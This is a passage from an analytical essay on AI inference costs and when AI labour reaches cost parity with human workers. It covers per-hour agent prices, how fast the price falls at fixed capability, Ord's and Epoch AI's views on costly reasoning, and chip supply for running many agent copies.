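GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. A forecaster who measures cost parity on short tasks and assumes it holds for long ones could be badly wrong.

These are also prices for attempts that fail half the time. Suppose an engineer has to redo every task the agent fails, and checking the result costs nothing. Using the agent then costs its own hourly rate plus half the engineer's $120, so it saves money only if the agent's rate is below $60 an hour. With GPT-5, the total is $73 an hour on the 45-minute tasks, well below the engineer's rate, but $180 on the two-hour tasks. Checking takes time in practice, which lowers the $60 limit.

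Ord acknowledges weaknesses in the chart. METR's prices for the OpenAI models appear to be estimates based on an older model, o1, and he suspects the true costs are several times lower. METR also wanted to find each model's best performance and often kept spending after the model had stopped improving. Ord avoids most of this problem by reading points off the curves instead of using total spending. With so few models, the upward trend in hourly cost is only moderate evidence, as Ord says.

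### How fast the price falls afterwards

If an AI is too expensive when it can first do a task, the forecasts depend on how soon it gets cheaper. Davidson allowed for expensive first versions but had no measurements of how long they take to get cheaper. Several researchers have since tried to measure how fast prices fall for a given level of performance.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of achieving a given benchmark score changed over time. It uses price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, recovered from the Internet Archive, and multiplies each model's prices by the tokens it used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). This gives the cost of a whole run, which depends on both the price of tokens and the number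 used. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a single measure of capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks, to calculate how the price of a token at constant capability changed across the whole market between January 2025 and July 2026. The table compares the results with Cotra's chip-price trend. The last column gives the time it would take for the price of an hour of AI work to fall from $360 to $36.

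| What the estimate follows | Price falls each year by a factor of | Years from $360 to $36 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: chip prices only | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: best-value models, GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) | 1.4 |
| Best-value models, AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 0.9 |
| Best-value models, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 1.5 |
| All models, GPQA Diamond | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.7 |
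| Zhu: a token at constant capability | 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) | 4.5 |
| The same models from month to month | 1.07 | 33 |

Buyers may not notice the decline because, as the last row shows, companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so a customer benefits only by switching.

The best-value estimates are more relevant to a firm deciding whether to automate a task, because the firm can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. They support the premise that running costs fall quickly after an ability appears, much faster than chip prices. But the evidence is weakest for software work, which is closest to a real job. The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

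Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but his data don't establish whether it fell, because all twelve of his intervals for per-task rates include zero. He had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. He cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. His per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, so his result can't confirm or refute theirs.

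Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the price decline. If the answers to a test have leaked into training data, a small, cheap model can match an expensive one on the test but do worse in actual use. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale. With one standard correction for measurement error, excluding those six lowers the estimated yearly fall in the log price by 0.40, which is large relative to his estimates of 0.34 to 0.89.

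Part of the fall comes from a reduction in F. Gundlach and colleagues isolate this part by looking at the prices of open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and dividing out the improvement in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their GPQA figure of 3.2 and notes that it is close to the rate at which training becomes more efficient. If F keeps falling at this rate, forecasts that hold it constant for decades greatly overestimate the cost of AI work in later years.

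An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found much larger declines, with token prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of this range to hardware and pricing, and part to developers spending more on training to get a smaller model. This extra spending on training is an example of the trade-off between training and runtime compute described earlier.

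### Whether first versions stay expensive

Although the price of reaching a given score has been falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top model of the day on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one run of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Higher spending accompanied roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, but a much smaller share on the other two benchmarks.

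Ord draws a pessimistic conclusion from trends like these. In a separate essay, he argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning. Users then pay for that reasoning on every task, whereas they share the cost of training. He based this partly on a chart for OpenAI's o1, in which letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

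Epoch AI replied that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that newer training methods have improved the returns. It accepted that reinforcement learning brings new abilities largely through longer outputs, and that these abilities can be expensive at first, but it disagreed about how long they stay expensive. In the FrontierMath example, the cost of reaching 27% fell about threefold in eight months, even though each token of the newer model cost more. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

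One can compare the two positions by calculating the wait for cost parity:

Years to parity = log(first cost / wage) / log(yearly fall in price)

Davidson describes an AI that costs $10,000 an hour at first and would take 20 years to reach $36 an hour through falling chip prices alone. It would take about two and a half to three and a half years if its price fell five- to tenfold a year, but 11 years at Zhu's market-wide rate. So Epoch AI's argument is strong for a fixed task, provided that the benchmark trends carry over to real work. Epoch AI doubts that they fully will. Small models made by imitating large ones seem more brittle, and there may be a size below which no model can work well as a general agent.

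Ord's argument is stronger for the newest abilities, which are the ones that matter for the date of transformative AI. Suppose each year's new abilities initially cost three times as much per hour as the previous year's, and prices then fall fivefold a year. Abilities that appear one year apart become affordable about 1.7 years apart, so each year's abilities take longer to become affordable than the last. At the other extremes of the measured ranges, where initial costs rise 18-fold a year and prices fall tenfold, they become affordable more than two years apart.

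It is less clear whether first costs rise that fast per hour of human work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why AI companies' bills go up: an agent may spend more on the same task, or take on a larger task that would also cost more to give to a person. Only the first makes AI less competitive. Redwood Research thinks most of the recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. Ord's hourly rates adjust for task size and still rise, but they cover only a handful of models from 2024 and 2025.

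### Chips and copies

Denain and colleagues also test the supply condition for a single company. From press reports, they estimate that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s in 2025, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Combining this with figures on ChatGPT use, they estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the work of 80 million people if they convert tokens at human thinking speed, or 2.4 million to 24 million if they use the METR tasks. Their overall median is 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

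With F at 10¹⁶, the same chips could do the daily work of only about 35,000 people. Cotra's figure gives about the right price for current tasks, but a workforce 200 times too small. Even 35,000 exceeds the staff of the leading AI companies, which Denain and colleagues put at about 10,000. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent progress. The premise that a developer has enough chips to run many AI researchers holds up well if those researchers can work with roughly today's token budgets. If the first ones need a thousand times as much reasoning, the estimated workforce falls from 7 million to 7,000.

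The supply condition is much harder to meet for the whole economy, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than seven million. Epoch AI's overview *The finances of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. One running agent isn't equivalent to one human worker, but the lower figures suggest that chips would run short if frontier models had to replace most office staff in the next year or two.

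Worldwide chip counts also overstate how many chips are available to run the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists smaller developers, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems among the likely other users.

According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while the chips' total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a forecaster who looked only at FLOP/s would have missed much of the growth. But token use at Google and across all providers has been rising about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to make frontier models more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller ones. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens for tools that assist them but don't replace them. Over an eight-hour day, that is $37.50 an hour, about what a moderately paid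 office worker earns in a rich country.

Zhu found that half of the decline in his price index came in two months of 2025, and that the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The pause gives some support to Davidson's warning that demand could push prices back up. A chip shortage could produce such a pause, but so could a few months without an important cheap release. Posted prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

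Forecasts of the number of agents inside AI companies are far above what anyone has reported. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million agent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The investor Tunguz, writing about figures from OpenAI, describes a top researcher there as directing four agents in parallel. That is far fewer than the 30 much faster agents per engineer in the definition of a superhuman coder.

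The same figures suggest that the extra work is expensive. Tunguz reports a 40-fold increase in spending on compute for three times as many hours of work. If both numbers refer to the same agents, the compute cost per hour rose about 13-fold. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. His account is second-hand and doesn't separate harder tasks from wasted effort. The increase happened at a company with better access to chips than almost any customer, and it fits Ord's finding that long tasks cost more per hour.
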